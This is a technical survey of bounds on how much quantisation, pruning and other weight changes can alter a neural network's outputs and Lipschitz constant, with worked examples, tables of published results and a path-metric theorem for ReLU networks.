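A parameter bound limits the output change to at most a constant times a distance between the two sets of weights. The usual distance is δ, the largest change in any single weight. The constant depends on coarse properties such as depth and width, so the same bound applies to a whole class of networks. Below, every input entry lies between 0 and 1, and the output change is the largest change in any output entry.

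Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2022), in *Approximation speed of quantized vs. unquantized ReLU neural networks and beyond*, study ReLU networks with L layers of at most N neurons. In the explicit form that Houache and colleagues give, the largest absolute row sum of every layer must be at most r, before and after the change, and r must be at least 1. The bound is then

output change ≤ 2 × N × L² × r^(L−1) × δ.

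Gonon and colleagues also prove that any constant that works for every network in their class must be at least proportional to L × r^(L−1). Therefore, no proof that covers the whole class can remove the exponential growth with depth.

When weights are rounded, the number of bits per weight must grow in proportion to the depth to keep the output error below a fixed level for every network in the class. Each extra layer multiplies the constant by about r, so the quantisation step must shrink by the same factor. If r = 2, each extra layer requires about one more bit per weight. This requirement comes from the worst network in the class, so a particular trained network may need far fewer bits.

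*Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (Isaev, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that assumes only that all weights and biases lie between −1 and 1, and uses no norms. The output changes by at most δ × (L + 1) times the product of (width + 1) over the input and all hidden layers, where L now counts only the hidden layers. The 1 added to each width accounts for the bias. With ten inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, the factor multiplying δ is already 3 × 11³ = 3,993.

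Isaev and colleagues use the result to estimate how many networks it takes to approximate every member of a class. Only the logarithm of that number enters their error estimates, so a loose constant has little effect on them. It matters much more when checking whether one particular network still works after its weights are perturbed.

Houache and colleagues tighten the bound of Gonon and colleagues in two ways, assuming the biases do not change. They replace N × L² with the sum of the layer widths, excluding the output layer. They also replace r^(L−1) with a product of the layers' own row sums, leaving out the one layer whose omission makes the product largest, so one layer's large row sum is no longer used for every layer. If the network has biases, the product may also start at a later layer, because a bias can produce large activations even when the earlier weights are small. Their version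 does not require r to be at least 1.

A network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons, one output and no biases illustrates how much each simplification loosens the bound. Every weight increases from 0.2 to 0.21, so every row sum in the three weight matrices increases from 2 to 2.1.

| Bound | Information used | Limit on the output change |
|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer, with row sums | row sum and error of each layer | 1.26 |
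| Houache and colleagues | width and row sum of each layer, δ | 1.32 |
| Gonon and colleagues | depth, largest width, largest row sum, δ | 7.9 |
| Isaev and colleagues | depth, widths, δ | 39.9 |

If all ten inputs are 1, the output rises from 8 to 9.261, so the layer-by-layer bound is exact.

### Why the bounds are usually loose

That network is an unusually bad case because all its weights and all the changes are positive. If each weight is instead 0.2 or −0.2 at random, and each change is 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the limits in the table stay the same because none of them depends on signs. But the typical output change falls to about 0.01, less than a hundredth of the smallest limit.

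The layer-by-layer bound is exact only if each layer outputs a vector as long as its norm allows and the weight error stretches that vector as much as it can. Every later layer must then stretch the resulting difference as much as its norm allows, as the product bound also requires. The differences from separate layers must also point the same way at the output, so that their lengths add up.

Tsai and colleagues describe similar conditions for their margin bound. In their three-layer example, the worst case can occur if all final weights are positive, each weight for one class exceeds the corresponding weight for the other, and all rows of the middle layer have the same absolute sum. There is little reason to expect trained networks to meet such conditions. Each layer that doesn't meet them multiplies the gap between the bound and the real change by another factor, so the gap tends to grow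 exponentially with depth.

### Tests on image classifiers

Houache and colleagues measured this gap on three pretrained image classifiers: ResNet18, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2. They removed the normalisation layers, which their theorem does not cover, and reported similar accuracy without them. They used only the convolutional part of each network for the bounds.

Convolutional layers allow an even tighter bound. The general bound multiplies δ by the full width of a layer, which for an image is the number of pixels times the number of channels. But each output of a convolution depends only on the small patch under the filter, so the bound can replace the full width with the number of weights applied to that patch. For ResNet18, this reduces the figure from about 800,000 to 4,609.

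| Network | Layers | Largest row sum | Average row sum in the new bound | Improvement over the older bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 18 | 84 | 44 | 10^8 |
| ResNet50 | 50 | 108 | 37 | 10^27 |
| MobileNetV2 | 53 | 101 | 9 | 10^56 |

The average is a geometric mean, so raising it to the power L − 1 gives the product in the bound. For MobileNetV2, replacing 101 with 9 accounts for a factor of about 10^55, almost the entire improvement. Most of its layers have small row sums, but the older bound used the largest row sum for every layer.

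Even so, the new bounds are vacuous. They are about 10^32 for ResNet18 and 10^53 for MobileNetV2, while the largest output errors that Houache and colleagues observed were around 10^3. Finer rounding would help little, because each extra bit only halves δ, so bringing the ResNet18 bound below 1 would take more than a hundred extra bits per weight.

Houache and colleagues point out that the bounds follow the same trend as the measured error when the number of bits changes. This is weak support for the bounds, since any bound proportional to δ halves with each extra bit, however wrong its constant is.

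They also tested how many bits the networks needed to recover their original accuracy on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (coloured objects). With weights rounded down to the grid, ResNet18 needed 12 bits on MNIST and MobileNetV2 needed 20, while ResNet50 had not recovered at 24. On CIFAR-10, ResNet50 needed 18 bits. Depth seems to matter, but it cannot be the only factor, because MobileNetV2 needed fewer bits than ResNet50 on MNIST despite having slightly more layers, and ResNet50 needed different numbers of bits on the two datasets.

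Rounding to the nearest grid value instead of always rounding down saved about 4 bits on average. Houache and colleagues attribute the saving to a smaller δ, but rounding to nearest only halves the largest possible error, which accounts for one bit. The rest probably comes from the signs of the errors, which are all the same when rounding down. For the earlier 512 by 512 layer, the layer error is about 256 steps when rounding down and 13 when rounding to nearest, a ratio equivalent to 4.3 bits. The close match may be a coincidence, since the layers in these classifiers have other shapes, but a bound based on δ cannot reflect the effect of the signs.

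In a separate test, Houache and colleagues trained four fully connected networks with 5, 7, 9 and 11 layers on MNIST. Their bound was tighter than the older one by a factor that grew with depth from about 10^3 to 10^8. The ratio of their bound to the measured error also grew with depth, though more slowly than the older bound's ratio.

Depth alone does not make the layer-by-layer bound vacuous. For a 50-layer network with spectral norms of 1 and layer errors of 0.01, the bound is 0.64 for an input of length 1. Doubling both the norms and the errors leaves the relative errors unchanged but raises the bound to about 7 × 10^14.

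## Bounding the input sensitivity of the changed network

The layer errors also limit how sensitive the changed network can be to its inputs. By Weyl's inequality, the spectral norm of changed layer l is at most s_l + e_l. Multiplying over the layers gives

Lip(f′) ≤ (s_1 + e_1)(s_2 + e_2) … (s_L + e_L).

Unlike the bound on the output change, this one does not depend on the input's length or on the biases.

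### How fast the product bound can grow

Dividing by the original product bound leaves a growth factor of (1 + e_1/s_1) … (1 + e_L/s_L). Since 1 + t never exceeds exp(t), the factor is at most

exp(e_1/s_1 + … + e_L/s_L).

If every layer has s = 2 and e = 0.1, as in the earlier three-layer example, the product bound can grow by 332% over 30 layers. The exponential formula gives a slightly higher limit of 348%, but it is easier to solve for the allowed error. To keep this limit below 10%, the relative errors must add up to no more than 0.095, or about 0.3% per layer over 30 layers.

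These figures are upper limits. Errors of the same size could also reduce every norm from 2 to 1.9, which would lower the 30-layer network's product bound to 21% of its original value.

An engineer who has the new weights should therefore compute their spectral norms directly, and propagate the layer errors only when the new weights are unknown. The 512 by 512 layer from earlier has a spectral norm of 2 and a typical 4-bit rounding error of 0.37, so by Weyl's inequality its new norm is at most 2.37. But if the errors behave like independent noise, their variance adds to that of the weights, and the new norm is only about 2.03. Over ten such layers, the bound propagated from the layer errors grows by a factor of 5.5, and the bound recomputed from the new weights grows by a factor of about 1.18.

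Some architectures do not multiply errors over layers. An equilibrium network applies one layer repeatedly until its state z stops changing, then outputs that state. Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026), in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, study a type in which a matrix W acts on the state and a matrix U acts on the input. The smallest eigenvalue m of the symmetric part of I − W must be positive to guarantee that the state settles. They prove that a change to W with spectral norm e lowers m by at most e and raises the Lipschitz constant of the map z → (I − W)z by at most e.

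The definition of m also implies that the settled state moves at most ‖U‖/m times as far as the input, where ‖U‖ is the spectral norm of U. If U stays the same, the change raises this bound to ‖U‖/(m − e). In a network that Li and colleagues trained on MNIST, m was 0.227 and 8-bit rounding gave e = 0.035, so the bound rises by 18%. The bound grows without limit as e approaches m. In their tests, networks rounded after training settled with 5 or more bits but not with 3 or 4.

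### Why the true constant can jump

The product bound changes smoothly with the weights, but the Lipschitz constant itself may not. Consider a network with two inputs, x and y, and two ReLU neurons that both compute ReLU(x). The output subtracts one from the other:

f(x, y) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) = 0.

Its Lipschitz constant is 0. Now change one first-layer weight from 0 to a small positive number e:

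f′(x, y) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + ey).

Changing the weights changes the output by at most e|y|, because ReLU is 1-Lipschitz. But where x is negative and x + ey is positive, only the second neuron is on, and f′ equals −(x + ey). A small change in x there changes the output by the same amount, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 1 for every e above 0. Its exact value is √(1 + e²). For e = 0.01, the product bound rises only from 2 to 2.000025. It remains valid because it does not depend on the cancellation that kept the original constant at 0.

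The jump happens because a ReLU neuron's slope is either 0 or 1, and a small weight change can switch it from one to the other. In the example, both neurons originally switched at x = 0, so they always cancelled. After the weight change, they switch at different points and don't cancel between those points.

A bias change can have the same effect. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + e) also has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and stays within e of zero. Its product bound is exactly 2 for every e, since the weight matrices have not changed.

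Where no neuron switches, the slope changes only a little. Both networks then act as linear maps with the same neurons active, and the layer-by-layer argument limits the spectral norm of the difference between their matrices to (s_1 + e_1) … (s_L + e_L) − s_1 … s_L. For the three-layer network, this is again 1.261. A neuron cannot switch if its input before the activation is further from zero than the weight change can move it. Without biases and for inputs of length 1, the weight change can move these values by at most 0.1 in the first hidden layer and 2.1² − 2² = 0.41 in the second. Every neuron has to meet this condition, which is difficult in a wide network because some neurons usually have values close to zero before the activation.

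Smooth activations remove the jump on bounded inputs. If tanh replaces ReLU in the example and |y| is at most 1, the Lipschitz constant is at most 1.26e, so it goes to zero as e does. If y is unbounded, the constant can still come arbitrarily close to 1 however small e is, because a large enough y completely separates the two tanh curves.

Such a jump can only increase the Lipschitz constant. For some pair of inputs, the original network's outputs differ by almost as much as its Lipschitz constant allows. A small weight change barely moves either output, so the outputs still differ by almost as much, and the changed network's Lipschitz constant can't be much lower.

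Random tests can miss the steep region. In the ReLU example with e = 0.01, that region covers 1/400 of the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1, so a thousand random points would all miss it about 8% of the time. Smaller values of e make it even harder to find.

### A bound for inputs a known distance apart

The output change does limit how differently the changed network treats two inputs that are some distance apart. Let r be the distance between inputs x and y, and let Δ(x) and Δ(y) bound the output changes at those inputs. Going from f′(x) to f(x), then to f(y), then to f′(y), gives

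‖f′(x) − f′(y)‖ ≤ Lip(f) × r + Δ(x) + Δ(y).

This bound holds even if the Lipschitz constant has increased sharply. In the ReLU example it becomes e times the sum of the two |y| values, so the steep region can produce only a small difference in the output. The bound is loose for very small input changes because the two Δ terms do not shrink with r.

The formula does not improve on the changed network's product bound if all its terms are computed from the same spectral norms. For networks without biases, Δ(x) is then ‖x‖ times the difference between the changed and original product bounds. The distance r between two inputs is at most the sum of their norms, so the changed product bound times r is never larger than the new bound.

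The formula helps when a better method has provided a smaller constant for the original network. Suppose that the three-layer network has a product bound of 8 but a proven Lipschitz constant of 3. For inputs of length 1 that are 1 apart, the formula gives 3 + 2 × 1.261 = 5.52, while the changed product bound gives 9.26. If the inputs are 0.1 apart, the formula gives 2.82 and the changed product bound gives 0.93. Both bounds are valid, so one can always use the smaller. Measured output changes can also replace the calculated Δ terms, but the result then covers only the measured inputs.

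### Rounded activations

Many low-precision chips round the activations as well as the weights. Rounding is a step function, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. With a quantisation step of 1, the numbers 0.499 and 0.501 round to 0 and 1, so a difference of 0.002 becomes 1. The ratio of output difference to input difference grows without bound as the two inputs approach the midpoint from opposite sides.

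A usable substitute allows for one extra step. Let q(a) be the nearest multiple of D to a. Rounding moves each number by at most D/2, and so

|q(a) − q(b)| ≤ |a − b| + D.

For two vectors with n entries, the extra term is at most D√n. Later layers amplify it like any other difference. Suppose the three-layer network keeps its original weights but rounds the outputs of its two hidden layers, each with 100 neurons, with D = 0.01. Each rounding adds at most 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. The second and third layers amplify the first addition to at most 0.4, and the third layer amplifies the second to at most 0.2, so outputs for inputs a distance r apart differ by at most 8r + 0.6.

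Comparing the rounded and unrounded networks on a single input requires only half the extra term, because only one of them rounds. *When Bits Break Recourse* handles activation rounding this way, adding one more error per layer to the layer-by-layer argument.

A step function is also flat between its jumps, so different inputs can produce identical results. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) tested this on language models by rounding their internal vectors, without retraining. No two prompts in the test sets produced the same rounded vector at 8 bits, but a small number did at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

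Flatness can also make a network look safer than it is. Many attacks use the gradient, which shows the direction in which a small input change affects the output most. The gradient of a step function is zero almost everywhere, so these attacks can fail even when a harmful input is nearby. Researchers testing rounded networks therefore usually ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, or reuse attacks built on the unrounded network.

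### Carrying over a certified radius

For a certificate for the original network to cover the changed one, it must account for both effects of the weight change. The weight change shifts the scores at the original input, which reduces the margin. It may also make the network more sensitive, so that a smaller change to the input can use up the remaining margin.

Write P for the original product bound, P′ for the bound on the changed one, and M for the original network's margin at x. Suppose that an input change of length r moves x to x + d. The scores f′(x + d) differ from f(x) by at most the weight change's effect at x + d plus the input change's effect on the original network. If all biases except those of the last layer are zero, and those stay the same, this gives

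‖f′(x + d) − f(x)‖ ≤ (P′ − P)(‖x‖ + r) + P × r = (P′ − P)‖x‖ + P′ × r.

The predicted class is safe while this is less than M/√2. Solving for r gives

new certified radius = (M/√2 − (P′ − P)‖x‖) / P′.

For the three-layer network, P = 8 and P′ = 9.261. Take an input of length 1 with a margin of 20. The original radius is 20 / (√2 × 8) = 1.77. The new one is

(14.142 − 1.261) / 9.261 = 1.39.

The increase in sensitivity alone would lower the radius to 1.53, and the output change accounts for the rest of the reduction. The last-layer biases matter in this example, because without them an input of length 1 could not have a margin above √2 × 8 = 11.3. If the hidden layers also round their outputs as above, the numerator falls by another 0.33 and the radius becomes 1.36.

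If the margin is below 1.78, the numerator is negative and no robustness guarantee carries over to the changed network, although it may still be robust. If the new weights are available, it is better to run the changed network on x, measure its margin, and divide that margin by √2 times the network's recomputed product bound.

A certificate for the original network can also carry over to the changed one without a Lipschitz constant, if a bound on the output change holds throughout the region of interest. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) works in the opposite direction, verifying a pruned network, which is easier, and transferring the result to the original. If no score differs by more than τ between the two networks anywhere in the region, the margins differ by at most 2τ, and so does the smallest margin in the region.

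Suppose τ is 0.3. If the pruned network's smallest margin is 1.0, the original's is at least 0.4, so the original is robust throughout the region. If the pruned network's smallest margin is −0.6 or lower, the original is not robust either. Between −0.6 and 0.6, the comparison doesn't determine whether the original is robust. The theorem is symmetric, so it can also be used to certify the pruned network from the original's margins. Solvers that compare two networks directly can give a much smaller τ than a product of norms.

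Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, can also provide a certificate. It works for networks with rounded activations too, because averaging over the noise smooths out the steps. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) presents an algorithm that reuses the original network's certification results to certify an approximated version.

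The original network's guarantee can be reused when the changed network rarely disagrees with it. For example, if Gaussian noise has standard deviation 0.5 and the original network gives the same answer on at least 99% of noisy copies, the standard formula gives a radius of 1.16. If the changed network disagrees with the original on at most 1% of copies, it gives that answer on at least 98%, so its radius is at least 1.03. Both percentages normally come from sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

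### Measured sensitivity

Calculations based on the product bound are loose because the bound itself is loose. For ResNet50, Khromov and Singh found that the bound exceeds the steepest measured response by about 40 orders of magnitude. This gap is far larger than any plausible effect of rounding, since an error of 5% in each of 50 layers raises the bound by a factor of only 11.

Khromov and Singh checked whether they had missed much steeper responses by testing a smaller network, ResNet18, on a million mixtures of the 1,000 training images to which it responded most steeply. The measured responses rose by less than a factor of two. This supports using the measured value as an estimate for natural-looking images and their mixtures, but such a search could still miss a narrow region like the one in the ReLU example.

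Their experiments also show that the product bound can grow much less than the measured sensitivity, meaning the network's steepest response. Training is itself a large weight change, and they tracked both quantities while training fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals. With hidden layers of 256 neurons, the steepest response grew 63-fold and the product bound 66-fold. With 65,536 neurons, the response grew 40-fold but the bound only 10-fold.

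Measuring the network's response to the same inputs before and after a weight change is more informative, but it can take a lot of computation. Khromov and Singh estimate that finding the steepest response over all 1.2 million ImageNet training images takes almost as much computation as training the network, so they used samples of up to 200,000 images.

*Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) proves bounds on the true constant for random, untrained ReLU networks. With one hidden layer and d inputs, the constant is very likely to lie between 0.18√d and a fixed multiple of √d, whatever the width N. The product bound for the same network is about √2 × (√N + √d), so it keeps growing as the network widens. For deeper networks, the paper's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor that grows exponentially with depth,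 so they don't settle how depth affects the true constant.

The effect of noise on the true Lipschitz constant is easy to calculate for random networks. Adding independent Gaussian noise to Gaussian weights gives Gaussian weights with a larger variance. If the biases are zero, the changed network has the same statistics as the original with every layer scaled up. The 18% increase calculated above for ten recomputed layers then applies to the typical Lipschitz constant as well as to its bound. This calculation doesn't account for the structure of trained weights.

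Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Is Not Enough*, rounded the weights of the language model LLaMA-2-7B to different precisions and measured the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the vectors that represent the input tokens. The gradients rose noticeably at 3 bits, where the loss had barely changed, and sharply at lower precision.

They suggest a plausible cause. Many quantisers round weights so that each layer's output on sample data stays close to the original. The input gradient depends on the transposed weight matrix multiplied by a signal that travels backwards through the network, and a small error in the forward product does not guarantee a small error in this backward product. When Xu and colleagues added a term that preserves the backward product, average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 46.0% to 46.7%, compared with 62.0% for the unrounded model. Most of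 the lost accuracy therefore seems to have another cause or to need a better remedy.

The measurement is also an imperfect estimate of the Lipschitz constant. Xu and colleagues use the average gradient in place of the largest one, but Khromov and Singh warn that the average alone cannot support claims about the Lipschitz constant. The gradient of the loss also grows when a model assigns less probability to the correct token, even if its scores are no more sensitive to the input. This effect should matter little at 3 bits, but it could explain part of the rise at lower precision.

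### Pruning and ill-conditioned weights

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* that pruning a network to high sparsity can make it easier to fool even as its Lipschitz bound falls. They start from an earlier theorem for weights removed at random, which gives an upper bound on the expected local Lipschitz constant that falls as more weights are removed. Moderate pruning should therefore make the network more robust. But heavy pruning also tends to increase the condition number of a weight matrix (its largest singular value divided by its smallest).

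If a matrix has condition number κ, changing an input by 1% of its length changes the output by at most κ% of the output's length. *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space* (2018) connected high condition numbers with vulnerability to adversarial attacks, and reduced condition numbers with a training penalty that pushes weight matrices towards orthogonality.

Matrices with the same Lipschitz constant can differ in how well they preserve a signal, and the condition number reflects this difference. The two-by-two identity matrix and a matrix that multiplies the second coordinate by 0.001 and leaves the first unchanged both have spectral norm 1, but their condition numbers are 1 and 1,000. The second matrix never responds more strongly than the first to any input change, but noise can hide a useful signal in its second coordinate. It maps the input (0, 1) to an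 output of length 0.001, while noise of 0.01 in the first coordinate changes the output by ten times that length.

In terms of the certified radius, pruning has reduced the margin more than the Lipschitz constant. The two views are therefore compatible, since a lower Lipschitz constant protects a prediction only if enough margin remains. For the same reason, a high condition number is harmless when the weakened directions carry no useful information. For example, pruning all the weights into one neuron makes the condition number infinite under Feng and colleagues' definition, even if the network's predictions didn't depend on that neuron.

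The theorem does not establish the claimed trade-off. It states that the local Lipschitz constant, divided by twice the norm of the weights, is at most the condition number. The proof treats the network as a single matrix, for which this ratio is at most 1. A condition number is always at least 1, so the inequality holds however many weights are pruned and cannot show that pruning raises the condition number.

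The experiments provide stronger evidence. Feng and colleagues trained image classifiers to withstand attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255, while keeping only 10% or 5% of the weights. They compared their method with HYDRA and MAD. The table shows the accuracy of a large network, WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

| Method | 90% of weights pruned | 95% pruned |
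|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 49.2% | 47.5% |
| MAD | 49.5% | 47.6% |
| Feng and colleagues, without their penalty | 49.9% | 45.6% |
| Feng and colleagues, with their penalty | 54.1% | 53.5% |

The extra pruning causes a drop of 4.3 percentage points without the penalty and only 0.6 with it. The penalty clearly helps, but the condition number may not be the reason. The penalty sums the logarithms of the layers' squared Frobenius norms, so smaller weights reduce it. Scaling down a whole matrix reduces its spectral norm without changing its condition number. Feng and colleagues observed lower condition numbers during training with their method, but the comparison does not separate the effect of lower condition numbers from that of smaller norms.

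They also report that moderate sparsity can help: accuracy under a weaker gradient attack rose from 68.7% without pruning to 72.8% at 90% sparsity. In their main results, the same architecture reaches only 57.6% at the same sparsity and under the same type of attack. A different training procedure may explain the gap, but the two sets of figures are not comparable. All these networks were trained for robustness along with pruning, so the results provide little evidence about pruning a finished network without retraining it.

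### Attacks before and after compression

Published tests give conflicting results on whether quantisation makes networks easier to attack. *GenoArmory* (2025) attacked models of DNA sequences and found that quantisation usually reduced the attacks' success. The reduction was large for DNABERT-2 and minimal for another model. Attacks were more successful after quantisation with a method designed to remove outliers than after conventional quantisation.

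*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) describes code-writing language models that failed after a trivial edit to the prompt, such as capitalising "Python" and adding "the", while their quantised versions still answered correctly. One explanation it offers is that rounded weights create thresholds that shield the model from small changes. This seems unlikely for changes to the input. The weights are fixed when the model runs, so rounding them leaves a continuous network continuous. Only rounding the activations creates thresholds in its response.

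Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, ran a more controlled comparison on two small networks that identify imagined movements from electrical brain signals. They used recordings from nine people, covering four classes of movement, and trained each network three times. The attack took 20 gradient steps from each of five random starting points and could change each entry of the standardised signal by up to 0.005.

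| Network | Version | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | original | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, rounded after training | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, retrained with rounding | 57.5% | 22.5% |
| EEGNet | 50% pruned | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| EEGNet | 70% pruned | 26.0% | 24.0% |
| ShallowConvNet | original | 57.7% | 42.4% |
| ShallowConvNet | 8-bit, rounded after training | 57.6% | 42.1% |
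| ShallowConvNet | 50% pruned | 57.5% | 42.1% |

Compression that preserved ordinary accuracy barely changed accuracy under attack. The 70% pruned network has the highest attacked accuracy of the EEGNet versions, but it is useless, since guessing among four classes would score 25%. A network can easily have low sensitivity if it no longer responds to the relevant parts of its input.

To test whether rounding only hid the gradient, Rehman and Shafique designed attacks on the original EEGNet and applied them to the version rounded after training. These attacks reduced the rounded network's accuracy to 22.8%, almost the same as the 22.6% from attacking it directly. If rounding had only hidden the gradient, the attacks designed on the original network should have reduced accuracy noticeably more than the direct ones.

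Pruning changed which input perturbations were harmful, but it did not noticeably reduce the network's vulnerability to a direct attack. The average cosine between the input gradients of the original and the 50% pruned EEGNet was 0.921, equivalent to an angle of about 23 degrees. For 8-bit rounding it was 0.998, or under 4 degrees. Attacks designed on the original EEGNet caused 96% as much accuracy loss as a direct attack on the pruned network, and 99% as much on the rounded one. For ShallowConvNet the figures were 90% and 98%.

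Rehman and Shafique ran the attacks in a simulation of 8-bit rounding, so they also ran one trained version of each network on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer. The predictions on the Jetson matched the simulation's in 95% to 98% of cases, for both clean and attacked signals. The Jetson kept some operations in 32-bit precision, so this was not a test of a fully 8-bit network.

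## A bound based on paths through a ReLU network

The bounds so far measure a weight change by layer or by individual weight. In ReLU networks, both measures can be large even when the network's function has not changed. For any positive number a, ReLU(ax) equals a × ReLU(x). Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 therefore leaves the output unchanged. This is called neuron rescaling.

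The smallest example has one hidden neuron, f(x) = v × ReLU(u × x). The weights (u, v) = (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both give ReLU(x), so the output doesn't change. But the layer errors are 99 and 0.99, and the layer-by-layer bound is (1 + 99)(1 + 0.99) − 1 = 198 times |x|. A bound based on the largest weight change is 19,800 times the larger of |x| and 1. Both bounds grow without limit as the rescaling factor increases.

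Rescaling can also loosen the product bound. The function ReLU(x_1) + ReLU(x_2), with all its non-zero weights equal to 1, has a Lipschitz constant of √2, and the product bound is exact. Rescaling only the first neuron by 100 leaves the function unchanged but raises the product bound to about 100.

### Path products

A path runs from an input, through connected neurons, to an output. Its path product is the product of the weights along it. Rescaling a neuron by 100 multiplies one weight on each path through that neuron by 100 and divides the next by 100, so no path product changes. Each non-zero bias also starts paths, with the bias as the first factor in their products.

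Two quantities follow from the list of all path products:

- The **path norm** of a network is the sum of the absolute values of its path products.
- The **path metric** between two networks with the same architecture is the sum, over all paths, of the absolute difference between their path products.

The one-neuron example has only one path, and its weight product is 1 under both weight settings (1 × 1 and 100 × 0.01). The path metric between them is therefore 0, as is the change in output.

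### The theorem

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, proved that the path metric limits the output change if no weight or bias changes sign. A change to or from zero is allowed. For every input x,

sum of absolute output changes ≤ max(largest absolute input entry, 1) × path metric.

The maximum includes 1 to account for paths that start at a bias. Without biases, the largest absolute input entry is enough.

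The left-hand side adds up the absolute changes in all the outputs, so it is at least as large as both the Euclidean length of the output change and the change in the difference between any two scores. The perturbation therefore cannot change a classifier's prediction at x if the right-hand side is smaller than the margin. The Euclidean bounds need an extra factor of √2 for the same guarantee.

The theorem covers convolutions, average and max pooling, skip connections, and batch normalisation with frozen statistics, as is normal after training. A convolution is a layer with many shared weights, a skip connection adds shorter paths, and frozen batch normalisation only scales and shifts its input by constants. The theorem does not cover attention, layer normalisation or group normalisation. It also does not cover tanh or GELU, which lack the rescaling property.

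### Why it holds

For a given input x, a path is active if all the ReLU neurons on it are on. Each active path contributes its path product times the input entry where it starts, or times 1 if it starts at a bias, and the output is the sum of these contributions. If the original and changed networks have the same active paths at x, the theorem follows directly, because only the path products differ.

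Usually some neurons are active in one network and inactive in the other. The proof therefore moves the weights gradually from their old values to their new ones and applies the simple argument between switches. For a fixed input, the set of active paths changes only finitely many times, and the output doesn't jump when it does. Adding up the bounds for the stretches between switches therefore bounds the total change in output.

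This sum could be much larger than the path metric if path products rose and fell along the way. Suppose two consecutive weights change from (1, 4) to (4, 1). Moving both at constant speed takes them through (2.5, 2.5), so their product rises from 4 to 6.25 and falls back to 4. Gonon and colleagues instead move each weight from w to w′ so that its absolute value at time t is |w|^(1−t) × |w′|^t, with t running from 0 to 1. The product then stays at 4. In general, no path product both rises and falls, so the changes over the stretches add up to exactly the path metric. Weights equal to zero need a limiting argument because the formula requires non-zero values.

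### Why signs matter

Changing both weights of the one-neuron network from 1 to −1 turns ReLU(x) into −ReLU(−x). The path product is 1 in both cases, so the path metric is 0. But at x = 1 the output falls from 1 to 0, so no constant multiple of the path metric can bound this change. The same failure can occur in a large network when only two weights change sign.

Pruning always satisfies the sign condition. Rounding to nearest also satisfies it if the grid includes zero, because a positive weight then cannot round to a negative value. The condition fails when analogue noise pushes a small weight across zero, a memory fault flips a sign bit, or a quantiser that offsets earlier errors reverses the sign of a small weight.

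We can still use the theorem in these cases by applying it twice, with an intermediate network in which every weight that changes sign is zero. Gonon and colleagues use this step to extend a bound based on the largest weight change to weights with arbitrary signs, which doubles the bound. In the example above, both weights of the intermediate network are zero. Its path-metric distance to each of the other two networks is 1, so the output change at x = 1 is at most 2, while the actual change is 1.

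### Computing the path metric

Listing the paths is impossible for networks of practical size. ResNet-18 has about 10^53 of them, according to Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*. The path norm nevertheless takes only one forward pass:

1. Replace every weight and bias by its absolute value.
2. Replace each max-pooling operation by a sum, because the maximum would keep only one of the paths that meet there.
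3. Set every input entry to 1, run the network and add up its outputs.

All the numbers in this pass are non-negative, so ReLU has no effect, and multiplying out the layers produces the absolute product of the weights along each path exactly once. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre et al., 2023) extended this calculation to networks with pooling, skip connections and biases.

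For pruning, the path metric is the original path norm minus the pruned one. Every path product either stays the same or becomes zero, so the absolute differences add up to the difference between the two sums. The same formula works if rounding always moves weights towards zero, and it works with the two norms swapped if rounding always moves them away from zero. In these cases, two forward passes are enough to compute the metric. The printed version of Gonon and colleagues' lemma behind this shortcut compares only the sizes of the path products. The lemma also requires the products to have matching signs, which the theorem's condition guarantees.

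Rounding to nearest falls outside this exact case because some weights grow and others shrink. Suppose ReLU(x_1) + ReLU(x_2) becomes 1.1 × ReLU(x_1) + 0.9 × ReLU(x_2). Both path norms are 2, so their difference is 0, but the path metric is 0.2 and the output at (1, 0) changes by 0.1. In general, the difference between path norms is only a lower bound on the path metric, so it can't be used to guarantee a limit on the output change.

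A valid bound for rounding to nearest comes from another intermediate network, in which each weight takes whichever of its old and new values is closer to zero. Both steps then fall under the exact case, so the output change is at most the input factor times

old path norm + new path norm − 2 × intermediate path norm.

This takes three forward passes. Setting weights that change sign to zero in the intermediate network extends the formula to any finite weight change.

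Always rounding towards zero makes the metric easier to compute, but it doubles the largest possible error in each weight.

Rescaling does not affect the path metric, but it does affect the result of rounding. If both weights of the one-neuron network are rounded to multiples of 0.1, the weights (1, 1) stay as they are, while (100, 0.01) become (100, 0) and the output is always zero. The path metric between the original and rounded networks is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, which is correct because rounding changes only the second network's output.

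### How tight the bound is

The earlier network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten neurons and one output has 1,000 paths. If every weight rises from 0.2 to 0.21, every path product rises from 0.008 to 0.009261. The path metric is then 1.261, which equals the output change when all inputs are 1. The table compares this case with the version in which weights of 0.2 or −0.2 change by 0.01 or −0.01 at random.

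| Inputs between 0 and 1 | All weights rise | Random signs |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer bound, with row sums | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Path metric | 1.26 | about 0.60 |
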